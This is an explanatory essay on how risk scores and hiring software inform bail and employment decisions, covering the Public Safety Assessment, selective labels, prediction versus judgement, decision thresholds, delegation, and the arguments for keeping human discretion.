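# Human Discretion and Algorithmic Decision Support in Hiring and Judicial Decisions

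## How algorithms enter a bail hearing and a job search

Algorithmic decision support is software that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. Courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or face a new arrest. Employers use it to find, rank and interview applicants. Bail and hiring decisions both require guessing how someone will behave, such as whether a defendant will return to court or a new employee will do the job.

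Courts and employers use very different kinds of algorithms. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on risk tools in criminal courts and found that most tools in use appear to rely on classical statistics. The only working machine-learning system they could identify belongs to Pennsylvania's parole board. Hiring software is more varied, and some now runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

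### The bail hearing

In the United States, a judge holds a first-appearance hearing soon after an arrest and decides whether to release the person while the case is pending, and on what conditions. The person has not been convicted of the charge, and Imai, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that there is a consensus against jail before trial unless the risks of release are high enough. Judges look mainly at the risk that the person will miss a later court date and the risk of a new crime before the case ends. Arizona and Iowa have judges consider both risks among other factors, while New York's statute, as Imai and colleagues described it, concerned only the risk of a missed court date.

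A judge at a bail hearing has options other than detention. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of a randomised trial of the risk tool that Imai and colleagues studied, the judge chooses between a signature bond, a signed promise to return, and cash bail, a deposit. That choice does not settle who stays in jail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that some people pay the bail and leave, while some with a signature bond stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked for them to be held. Discretion is the judge's freedom to choose among the permitted outcomes, including against a tool's advice.

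A Dane County judge reads a police officer's sworn account of the incident. A defence lawyer may explain how long the defendant has lived in the area and whether they have a job or family there, and the prosecutor may add details of the arrest or the criminal record. Courts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) also give the judge a sheet of scores.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed the PSA in 2013. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by the initiative that guides courts in using the tool, its makers drew on roughly 750,000 cases from about 300 jurisdictions, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide. Staff fill in nine factors:

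- age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether an earlier charge was still pending
- any misdemeanour conviction
- any felony conviction
- any violent conviction
- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates before that
- any past sentence to incarceration

Race and gender are not inputs. The same initiative's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) requires staff to use only official adult records and to ignore anything the person says in an interview, so the job and family that the defence lawyer describes do not affect the score. Relevant facts available to the human decision-maker but not to the tool are called private information.

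A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do something. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The PSA predicts officially recorded events, so a crime that leads to no arrest does not count, but a citation for a new offence does.

The arithmetic is public. Take an invented defendant, 22 years old and facing a theft charge, with an earlier charge still pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give these results:

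| Factor | Answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Earlier charge pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any past conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
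| Missed court dates, older | No | 0 | – | – |
| Past sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Score** | | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | No flag |

The pending charge supplies three of the seven points for a new arrest. Someone with the same record who had already turned 23 would have two fewer points and score 4 instead of 5. A past sentence to incarceration would add two points and raise the score to 6, the top of the scale. The weights apparently come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the results rounded to whole numbers. A clerk could add the points on paper, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to use software to avoid errors and forbids them from combining the three scores into one.

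### From a score to a recommendation

A recommendation names a course of action (release, detain, interview, reject). Turning predictions like these into a recommendation requires a threshold, because someone has to decide how much risk is too much. For the PSA, local courts, prosecutors and public defenders together choose what each pair of scores should lead to, based on local law, policy goals and the services available (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022, *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*).

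New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) sets out the state's formula in twelve steps. A murder charge ends the process with "No Release Recommended", whatever the scores. A 6 on either scale leads to the same recommendation on a preliminary basis, as does the violence flag when the current charge is also violent. Most other cases go to a grid that combines the two scores into a level of supervision, from release on a promise to return up to electronic monitoring or home detention. Certain serious charges then raise the result by one level. At the last step, the harshest results drop to ordinary monitoring if the charge is too minor for the law to permit detention. The invented 22-year-old would go to the grid, but the same defendant with one past sentence to incarceration would start from a recommendation against release.

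In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, by contrast, the grid gives one of five risk levels, the violence flag raises it by one level, and the top level calls for a detention hearing.

The PSA's sponsors have moved away from formulas like these. In 2018 they replaced the older framework with a "release conditions matrix", which applies only after a judge has decided to release someone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to remove recommendations of detention or money bail, and automatic increases for serious charges, on the ground that a score should never by itself justify jailing someone. New Jersey's framework of November 2024 departs from that advice. Courts do have a reason to count the charge, because a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge scores very low on the PSA, as the initiative's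 own *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges. Any study of the PSA in a working court therefore also measures the effects of that court's formula.

The judge still makes the decision. Adopting the recommendation is deference, and departing from it is an override. Deference here includes both agreeing with the recommendation after studying the file and following it after looking only at the colour of the box on the grid.

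In bail, a false positive means restricting someone who would have caused no harm, and a false negative means releasing someone without conditions who then causes harm. A lower threshold for calling a person risky produces more false positives and fewer false negatives, and no statistic can determine which mix is right. Accuracy is a poor measure of a score's quality. If fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a tool that predicts "no" for everybody is right more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, or area under the curve, the chance that a randomly picked person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly picked person who did not. An AUC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

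The other well-known American tool is COMPAS, sold by the company Equivant, which courts also use at sentencing. It predicts recidivism, or a return to crime. The think tank R Street Institute (2023) lists its inputs only by category (criminal history, substance use, family, employment and education, living situation) because the specifics are proprietary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest something close to a weighted sum. COMPAS uses some of the life circumstances that the PSA leaves out, but a defendant cannot recalculate the score.

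### The hiring funnel

Software can enter hiring at more points than it can enter a bail hearing. Zhao and Wei (2026) warn against speaking of a single "match score", because finding people, checking them against requirements and recommending an interview are separate decisions with separate consequences. Their review, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, is built around 40 representative works.

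Before anyone applies, platforms suggest openings to job seekers and candidates to recruiters, which affects who ends up in the applicant pool. Once applications arrive, software extracts skills and work history from each résumé, removes people who fail a fixed requirement, and scores and ranks the rest. Commercial systems still rely on keyword search, fixed filters and human review, but they also use neural networks. Language models are now used for some of the reading. They can infer requirements that an advertisement leaves unstated, reorder a shortlist and set out the evidence on each criterion.

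Candidates then take a test or an interview, which software may conduct or grade. Some prototypes score the candidate against a rubric, using the interview transcript, résumé, job description and recruiters' comments. The shortlist then goes to a hiring manager, who decides on an offer. The newest systems are recruiting agents, which keep track of a case, use tools such as web search and choose their own next step. In the xbench benchmark, they map companies and find suitable people, as a headhunter would. None of the works that Zhao and Wei coded shows that such a system can safely make the final employment decision.

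A hiring manager's discretion is narrower than a bail judge's. The judge sees every defendant, whatever the score, while the manager can override the order of the shortlist but may never hear of applicants whom a filter removed earlier. The firm has delegated the decision about those applicants to the tool, even if a human signs every offer.

### The outcomes nobody sees

It is hard to tell whether a judge or an algorithm makes better bail decisions, because outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision let through. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge hears 100 defendants, releases 70 and detains 30. Police rearrest 14 of the 70, a rate of 20 per cent. Nobody knows how many of the 30 detained defendants would have been rearrested if the judge had released them.

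Suppose an algorithm also chooses 70 of the same 100 people for release. Sixty of its choices match the judge's, and the other 10 are people the judge detained. If 5 of the 14 rearrests came from the 10 people only the judge released, the shared 60 account for the other 9. The 10 people only the algorithm would release could add anywhere from 0 to 10 rearrests, so its total could be anywhere from 9 to 19, which may be much better or much worse than the judge's 14.

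One way to estimate the missing outcomes is to assume that the 10 would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. At 20 per cent they add 2 rearrests, which brings the total to 11, and the algorithm does better than the judge. But the judge detained these 10 and released others who look the same on paper. If something in the police affidavit explains the difference, the 10 are riskier than their records suggest, and the estimate makes the algorithm look better than it is. The estimate may be about right if the judge was merely tired or disliked their manner. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the case in which the judge has private information, where only a range of possible answers can be calculated. A single answer needs further assumptions, chiefly that among people with the same recorded facts, the judge's choice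 had nothing to do with how they would behave.

Selective labels also hide one of the two kinds of mistakes a judge can make. The 14 rearrests are false negatives and can be counted, but the false positives among the 30 detainees can't be, because a harmless detainee leaves the same record as a dangerous one. Developers face the same gap. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that past bail decisions censor the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict.

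Employers also lack outcomes for the people they turn away, usually for a larger share of cases. A firm that hires 10 of 100 applicants learns how only those 10 perform. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) mathematically models a manager who holds African American applicants to a higher bar than white applicants. The few who clear the bar are especially productive, so an algorithm trained on the firm's employees predicts higher productivity for African Americans. The more biased the manager was, the more African Americans the algorithm would hire. This result is theoretical and real firms may not fit the model, but it undercuts the common assumption that a tool trained on biased decisions must repeat the bias.

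### Three questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask separately whether a tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether people decide better when they have it, because an answer to one question does not settle the others. A tool can predict moderately well (AUCs for pretrial tools run from 0.64 to 0.73 in a review they cite) and still do no better than judges. Even a tool that predicts better than judges can have no effect on decisions if judges ignore it.

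Their notation shows why. The tool predicts from recorded facts, *f*(*X*). The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for facts the tool lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* for distractions such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. Whether the judge predicts better than the tool depends on how much *U* helps, how much *ε* hurts, and how consistently each uses *X*. In making the decision, the judge may also weigh deterrence or punishment, which no forecast covers.

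Each question also calls for different evidence. In the invented court, researchers could test the tool's predictions on the 70 released defendants, though those 70 are not typical of everyone arrested. To compare the tool with the judge, they would need a way to account for the 30 defendants whose outcomes are missing. To learn whether the judge decides better with the tool, they would need comparable hearings with and without the score sheet.

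## Gathering information versus making the judgement

A decision tool can take over work at any of five stages between the raw facts and the outcome. A bail score gives the judge a prediction and leaves the rest of the decision to the judge. Some tools do less, such as software that only transcribes an interview, and others do more, rejecting applicants before anyone has looked at their applications.

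| Stage | What the tool produces | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting facts | A criminal record, an interview transcript | Working out what the facts mean and noticing what nobody asked |
| Summarising | A one-page digest of a long file | Weighing the points in the digest and checking them against the file |
| Predicting | A score for the risk of a new arrest, an estimate of job performance | Adding facts the tool lacks and choosing how much risk to accept |
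| Recommending | "Release with monthly reporting", "invite to interview" | Accepting the advice or overriding it |
| Deciding | A rejection email that no employee reads before it goes out | Writing the rules beforehand and handling complaints afterwards |

A tool can complete one stage of hiring without human help and not be used at all in the next. Zhao and Wei therefore give each recruiting system two ratings, one for how much of the work it automates and one for what it may do without approval (observe, recommend, prepare an action, or carry it out). A program that interviews applicants unsupervised can have the highest permission rating even if a person makes every hiring decision.

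### Collecting facts and combining them

By the 1950s, psychologists were arguing about how to divide this work. Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction: applying a fixed formula, which he called mechanical or statistical, and relying on a skilled professional's overall judgement, which he called clinical. In 1966 another psychologist, Sawyer, objected that Meehl's comparison ignored how the information was collected. *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (Pederson, 1974), a thesis on choosing managers, describes the scheme Sawyer proposed instead.

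Sawyer thought researchers had paid too much attention to how professionals combine data and too little to how they produce it through their own observations. A professional can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, an interviewer may be good at noticing that a candidate dodges questions about a previous job, but bad at deciding how much that should count against ten years of experience.

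In Sawyer's scheme, collection is mechanical when rules laid down in advance leave no room for judgement, as with a standard test or a personnel record. It is clinical when it depends on the observer. The same split applies to combination, which gives four cells:

| | A person combines the information | A formula combines the information |
|---|---|---|
| **A person collects it** | Unaided interview, after which the manager forms an overall impression ("pure clinical") | Interviewer rates several traits and a spreadsheet adds up the ratings ("trait ratings") |
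| **A fixed procedure or machine collects it** | AI interview that a recruiter reads and evaluates; job test whose results a manager interprets ("profile interpretation") | Bail score; job test with a scoring formula ("pure statistical") |

A bail score belongs in the bottom right cell even if a clerk looks up the record and adds the points by hand, because the manual specifies what to count. A job test can go in either bottom cell, depending on whether a formula or a manager turns the results into a prediction.

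The AI interview is harder to place. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) calls AI interviewers "information-collection technologies", and in its field experiment human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions. That puts the AI interview at the bottom left. But the voice agents responded to what each applicant said, which a standard test cannot do, so the interviews were not fully scripted in advance. Pederson describes a continuum between clinical and mechanical data collection, and an AI interviewer falls somewhere along it.

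Sawyer's full scheme has another row, for decisions that use both kinds of information. An ordinary bail hearing belongs there because the judge combines a score sheet and the lawyers' accounts without a formula. Whether judges should combine them this way is a separate question. Sawyer's survey of 45 studies found formulas at least as accurate as people. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, found an advantage for formulas. *Making decisions from an interview* reports that adding up an interviewer's ratings by formula worked better than using the interviewer's overall verdict.

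Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist, rejected the labels in 1970. As Pederson recounts, Holt argued that people use judgement at every point, when they choose which outcome to predict, guess which traits matter, pick the instruments and check the data. He also thought comparisons between formulas and professionals were unfair, because a statistician uses one group's test scores to adjust the weights before making predictions for another group, while the professional usually gets no practice round. Holt wanted to give professionals one, so they could study which of their predictions were right and wrong before the real comparison.

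Other researchers replied that a professional who works this way does much the same thing as the statistician. That is a fair answer to the complaint about the contest, but it does not answer Holt's larger point. The makers of the PSA, for instance, chose to predict recorded arrests and to leave out what defendants say in interviews. They made these judgements years earlier for all defendants at once, so nobody exercises judgement about the individual defendant when the software adds up the points.

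### Prediction and judgement

Economists use the word "judgement" more narrowly. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, define prediction as using known information to generate new information, and judgement as working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew the payment was fraudulent, it would refuse. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and how much by paying a thief. A fraud detector supplies the probability of fraud, but someone has to work out the two losses, which takes time and effort.

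Much of what psychologists call clinical judgement is prediction in this sense. A bail judge is predicting when she estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing, and exercising judgement, as economists use the word, when she decides that a one-in-five chance does not justify a month in jail. A judge without an algorithmic tool does both together and may be unable to say afterwards whether she ordered detention because she thought the risk was high or because she had a low tolerance for it.

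The person who reads a prediction need not be the one who makes the judgement. Agrawal and colleagues imagine software reporting that a mass in a patient's liver has a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant. Someone must weigh a needless biopsy against a missed cancer, and they leave open whether that should be the radiologist or a colleague later in the process. Courts can similarly leave the weighing to the judge at each hearing or have a committee do it once.

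Standard decision theory treats the payoffs as known and the facts as uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues model the payoffs as uncertain too. In an invented example of their model, an employer can keep an agency temp, who is always worth 6, or hire an applicant, who is equally likely to be a specialist or a generalist. A new hire is worth 10 if the employer can use that type and 0 if it can't. The employer has not worked out which types it can use, and there is an independent 50% chance that it can use each one.

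| What the employer knows | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither the applicant's type nor which types are useful | 6 |
| The applicant's type, from a perfect prediction | 6 |
| Which types are useful, from judgement | 7 |
| Both | 8 |

Perfect prediction alone doesn't help the employer here, because a specialist is still equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. That averages 5, so the employer keeps the temp. Judgement alone helps only in the quarter of cases where both types turn out to be useful. With both prediction and judgement, the employer hires a specialist in half of all cases and keeps the temp in the rest.

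Those figures assume that judgement is free. In the model it causes delay, and delay shrinks the payoff. If *R* is the good payoff from hiring, *S* the safe payoff, *v* the chance that a given type is useful, and *k* the share of value left after the delay, then judgement is worth the trouble only if

*k* ≥ *S* / (*vR* + (1 − *v*)*S*).

In the example, that is 6/8. If the effort of thinking it through outweighs a quarter of the value, the employer does better to stick with the default and ignore the prediction, however accurate it is. The same could be true of a judge with many hearings and a very good risk score.

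People can also make the judgement in advance and write it into the software. Agrawal and colleagues argue that self-driving cars are possible because people can describe what a car should do in each situation, so the car only has to recognise the situation. Similarly, the people who wrote New Jersey's rule for murder charges decided what it would recommend before any defendant appeared. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) therefore reserves human judgement for decisions whose objective nobody can put into code.

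People will not necessarily continue to make the most complex decisions. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that very rare situations may also be easy to automate, because nobody knows what to do in them and a machine can apply the default as well as a person can. People would then be most useful in situations that are common enough to predict but too uncommon for anyone to have written a rule for them.

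Prediction and judgement are harder to separate in practice than in the model, because somebody has to choose what to predict. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this choice out. The PSA's new-arrest score counts an arrest for shoplifting the same as an arrest for assault, although a separate flag covers violence. A court that uses the score alone has accepted weighing the two arrests equally before it sets any threshold.

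### The value choice inside a recommendation

The threshold that turns a prediction into a recommendation depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Consider a judge who can only release or detain. Let *p* be the chance that the defendant would commit an offence if released, *H* the harm from that offence, and *L* the loss from jailing someone who would have done nothing. Release then costs *pH* on average and detention costs (1 − *p*)*L*. Detention costs less when

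*p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

This is a simplification. It counts no cost for jailing someone who would have offended, and it gives every offence the same harm. Even so, it shows how much the values matter:

| How the two mistakes compare | Detain above a risk of |
|---|---|
| An offence is four times as bad as a needless detention | 20% |
| They are equally bad | 50% |
| A needless detention is three times as bad as an offence | 75% |

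A defendant with a 35 per cent risk goes to jail under a 20 per cent threshold but is released under a 50 per cent one, on the same evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether 35 per cent should count as high risk, and whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold than others. In the formula, a larger *H* lowers the threshold, which is one reason to treat violent crime differently.

A threshold for detention also implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that 40 per cent of the people who score 6 in some court would be rearrested if released. Recommending detention for all of them implies that a rearrest is at least one and a half times as bad as a needless detention. The committee that wrote the rule may never have discussed this ratio, but any judge who follows the recommendation applies it. A judge who sees only the recommendation also cannot tell whether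 the defendant's risk was high or the committee's threshold was low. The judge needs to know which, because new facts about the defendant bear on the risk, while an objection that the committee was too cautious concerns the threshold.

In hiring, the threshold may be a pass mark that a vendor or personnel department sets. Sometimes nobody chooses it deliberately. For example, if a recruiter reads down a ranked list until the end of the workday, the threshold depends on how quickly they read.

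### Hard cases

When software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the recruiter decides among those 50, but the ranking has already settled the outcome for the other 950. The five stages would still class the software's work as prediction and the recruiter's as the decision. Reading the other 950 applications at three minutes each would take more than 47 hours, and although the recruiter could open application number 700, there is no reason to pick that one. Zhao and Wei point out that even a perfect ranking at a later step cannot recover a qualified candidate whom an earlier search missed. They also warn against treating missing information as a negative, for example by filtering out people who did not mention a work permit.

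A recruiter with the same two and a half hours but no software would also leave 950 applications unread, perhaps those that arrived last. The ranking may well be an improvement, but the recruiter still hasn't judged the people it excluded. The recruiter can, however, question the process. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, use the term "opportunity judgment" for the ability to see that a process could be started or improved. A recruiter would be using this ability if they noticed that all 50 applicants came from the same two employers and asked for a new search.

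AI interview software that gives the recruiter a transcript has collected information. If it also reports "communication: 2 out of 5", it has combined dozens of answers into a number, using somebody's idea of good communication. A recruiter who reads the transcript can decide that the candidate was brief rather than unclear and raise the grade. A recruiter who sees only the grades can still weigh communication against experience, but has no evidence for disputing the 2. The recruiting system in Zhao and Wei's worked example marks each criterion as supported, contradicted or unknown and cites the evidence, which makes checking easier, provided the recruiter follows the citations.

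A case summary makes no prediction or recommendation, but it can still affect a decision by leaving something out. For example, a summary might mention that a defendant missed a court date but not that they were in hospital at the time. A judge who reads it carefully might still detain the defendant. The full file is on the same screen and would take two minutes to check, but nothing in the summary gives the judge a reason to open it. Human clerks leave things out too. In court, a defence lawyer who knows about the hospital stay can bring it up, but a job applicant is usually not there when a recruiter reads a summary of their career, and may never learn what it left out.

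If a judge hears both sides, decides to release the defendant, and then has a machine draft the ruling, the machine has not influenced the choice to release, even though drafting is the last step before the order takes effect. But if the draft supplies details such as curfew hours or the people the defendant may not contact, and the judge signs without reading it, those details come from the machine, not the judge. Writing out the reasons for a decision can also reveal that they are weak, and a judge who receives fluent reasons from a machine loses that chance to reconsider. It is hard to say how often judges change their minds while writing.

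Finally, suppose court software fills in the recommended conditions of release. The judge can accept them with one click, or change them by opening a second form and typing an explanation. The judge has full legal discretion and may have read everything. But the extra form adds to the cost of judgement in the economists' model, and the judge will often accept the default if the case is close and the list of cases is long. Zhao and Wei call such a sign-off "decorative approval" when the reviewer lacks what would make it meaningful, which they say includes the pool of candidates, the filters, the evidence and the remaining uncertainty. Every procedure has some default, even a blank form if judges tend to write the same thing on it, so the details that matter are who chose the default and how much work it takes to depart from it.

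### A working test for delegation

Delegation means letting a tool's output settle the outcome, either formally or because nobody examines it. A useful test is whether the person could have reached a different result from material they had actually examined, and how difficult that would have been. The stage at which the tool is used is a less reliable guide, because an early summary can determine the outcome of a case and a ruling drafted at the end may have almost no effect on it.

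A file that nobody opened has not been examined, even if it was easy to open. The material must also be able to support a different result, and a column of grades without a transcript often cannot. Examining the material and overriding a result takes reading time and paperwork, and the reviewer may be blamed if the override goes wrong. The reviewer must also know where to look, which is too hard for the recruiter with 950 unread applications. These burdens vary, so delegation is a matter of degree. Laws on solely automated decisions have to draw a line somewhere in that range, and it need not match the line implied by this test.

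The test separates deferring to a tool from delegating decisions to it, which look identical in court records. Suppose two judges each follow the recommendation in 95 of 100 cases. One hears the lawyers, reads the police affidavit and usually agrees with the tool, while the other glances at the recommendation and signs. Both defer, but only the second has delegated the decisions. Their override rates are the same, so to tell them apart a researcher would need to know what each judge read and for how long, or to see what happened when the tool gave plainly bad advice.

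Agrawal and colleagues show in their 2018 model that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. The example of the agency temp suggests this can be sensible, because a better decision may not be worth the delay. A quick ranking may be good enough for 950 weak applications to a temporary job. But when a month in jail is at stake, the two minutes it takes to open the file are a small delay, and a court can shorten it by putting the relevant page of the affidavit next to the score.

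## Arguments for keeping human judgement, and the replies

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should never give computers tasks that demand wisdom, even if computers became able to do them. John McCarthy, another computing pioneer, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and he thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because even if a computer could judge cases, that would not settle whether it should.

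Many arguments for keeping human decision-makers rest on the mistakes that tools make, such as hiring software overlooking good candidates. A sufficiently accurate tool would defeat these arguments. Others would still apply to a tool that predicted perfectly, such as the argument that rejected applicants deserve an answer from a person.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who compared formulas with professional judgement, also supplied the best-known case for ignoring a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the equation. As an argument for human discretion, the story runs like this:

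1. Some cases turn on a fact so unusual that no formula includes it.
2. A person who handles the case will often notice the fact.
3. That person can tell such facts apart from ones that only look important.
4. So a person who may override the formula will predict better than the formula alone.

All three premises are empirical. The first is hard to deny, and the second is plausible wherever a judge hears lawyers or a manager meets candidates. The third is weaker. A broken leg is rare, easy to verify and almost decisive, but a bail judge more often notices that a defendant seems sorry, which is common, hard to verify and only loosely connected with returning to court.

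People who see too many exceptions to a tool's predictions make more mistakes than the tool would alone. Suppose a tool predicts whether each of 100 defendants will return to court and gets 80 right. A judge reverses 15 of its predictions. If the judge picks them at random, about 12 will have been correct and 3 will have been mistakes, so the total falls from 80 to 71. The reversals improve the total only if more than half of them correct a mistake, and the tool is wrong in only a fifth of cases. If the tool improves to 95 correct predictions, any 15 reversals will lower the total, because at most 5 can correct a mistake.

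When judges detain someone against the tool's advice, selective labels also keep them from learning whether the exception was justified, because no one can observe what that person would have done if released. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites studies in which probation officers' overrides made predictions less accurate.

Huq, a law professor, also objects that correcting a tool case by case leaves its flaw in place for everyone else. If a tool leaves out something relevant, he would rather improve the tool. Improving the tool works for facts that recur. For example, a court could start recording why people missed their hearings, so that a hospital stay no longer counts like a decision not to turn up. But a true "broken leg" case happens too seldom for any statistical method to give it a weight. Judges therefore still have a role in overriding the tool, if they do so rarely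 and on facts that somebody else could check.

### Noise and bias in human decisions

The case for rules does not depend on formulas being especially clever. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that professionals who should be interchangeable reach very different decisions on the same case, and that organisations seldom notice. They separate this scatter from bias, an error that leans the same way each time. For estimates of a single quantity, the two add up:

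average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a defendant's true chance of missing court is 30 per cent. Half the judges in a courthouse would put it at 10 per cent and the other half at 50. Their average is right, so they have no bias, but each is off by 20 points, and the average squared error is 400. A formula that always estimates 36 per cent is biased by 6 points and has no noise, so its squared error is 36. Averaging the independent estimates of four judges would cut the average squared error to 100, but it would take four times as much of the judges' time, and the formula would still do better.

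The example makes the formula look better than it is. Its errors would vary from one defendant to the next because it lacks facts such as whether the defendant has a job. Still, two defendants with the same record would get the same number on the same day. Judges' errors don't cancel out in a way that helps defendants. A defendant whose judge is too harsh spends just as long in jail even if the judge next door is too lenient.

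American federal judges gained more discretion in 2005, when the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines non-binding. Huq regards those guidelines as a very elementary algorithm. One study he cites found that differences between judges doubled afterwards, so that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. Huq admits that variation alone does not prove a system is flawed, because nobody can say which differences are unwarranted without a view of why courts punish. The guidelines were also rules for punishment, not predictions, so the episode is better evidence about rules than about risk scores.

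Defenders of algorithms also argue that officials can correct a biased formula once for every court that uses it, whereas they would have to change the habits of biased judges one at a time. Huq makes this point against people who hope that more human contact will make welfare offices more compassionate, since the officials there may be prejudiced too. The argument assumes that somebody looks for the bias and has the authority to fix it. Huq himself thinks many of the tools governments use are highly flawed.

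Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the inference that machines would decide better because humans decide badly. They argue that it overlooks how complex both kinds of decision are, and that deciding about people raises special emotional and moral considerations. The inference is also incomplete, because noise in human decisions is a reason to adopt a rule, and a rule need not involve machine learning. A checklist that a clerk adds up by hand also removes the noise. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, cite evidence that well-designed formulas of this kind are about as accurate as machine-learning models across a range of tasks.

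Data can settle whether people or formulas predict better in each court and job. If formulas predicted better everywhere, the broken-leg argument would fail as a general case for discretion, but the arguments about values, reasons and standing would remain.

### Punishment, mercy and fit

Courts must decide some questions that do not depend on what an offender will do next, such as how much punishment a burglary deserves or whether to spare an offender who is dying. No prediction, however accurate, can answer these questions, so a person must. The argument rests on the empirical premise that a given decision involves such questions, and decisions differ in this respect. Sentencing involves many of them. Punishment should not come into a bail hearing, where the main question of value is how much liberty to give up for how much safety.

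Huq is sceptical of most arguments for human decisions, but nonetheless considers machines unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, now or in the foreseeable future. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, finds the same difficulty in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Daly sees the ruling as an attempt to fit a bureaucratic tool to the moral judgement of sentencing.

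The strongest reply is that people can write values into a rule and publish it. Voters can read New Jersey's rule on murder charges and object to it, but they cannot see how an individual judge weighs liberty against safety, and the judge in the next courtroom may weigh them differently. This reply seems convincing for bail, where the value choice is largely about where to set a threshold.

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. One way to understand this is to imagine a legislature that cuts a third off the sentence of any parent of small children. Parents could then demand the reduction, because the law would require it. Mercy would be any further leniency a judge showed for a reason the legislature had not thought of.

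Huq answers that nobody has a claim to mercy, so it is a poor basis for a right to a human judge, and that it has become scarce in criminal justice anyway. These points count against a right, but they don't show that a legal system would lose nothing by removing the only official who can show mercy. Defenders of mercy must still accept that a judge who is free to spare one offender is also free to spare only those who remind the judge of a relative, which looks just like noise from outside.

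Hiring managers often call what scores leave out "fit". Part of fit is a prediction about whether someone will work well with colleagues. Wang and colleagues point out that a firm that hires the people with the highest predicted sales may sell less if they are rude to customers and to each other. An interviewer can rate candidates on how they treat others, and a formula can include the rating. Another part is a legitimate choice about what sort of firm to be, which the owners could also write down. If a manager still cannot say what fit means once those parts are written down, what remains is hard to distinguish from a preference for people like the manager.

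### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, which came to light only because one conscientious employee looked into it. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as the most powerful example on the other side. It supports the following argument:

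1. An official who refuses someone something important owes that person reasons they can understand and challenge.
2. A tool's output does not supply such reasons.
3. A human decision-maker would supply them.
4. So a human should make the decision.

The first premise is moral. The law professor Danielle Citron defended a version of it in *Technological Due Process* (2008), arguing that automated government systems were eroding people's right to be notified of a decision and have a chance to contest it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases it on a person's interest in speaking up for themselves. Someone who doesn't know how an institution makes decisions can't plan for them or hold the institution accountable afterwards.

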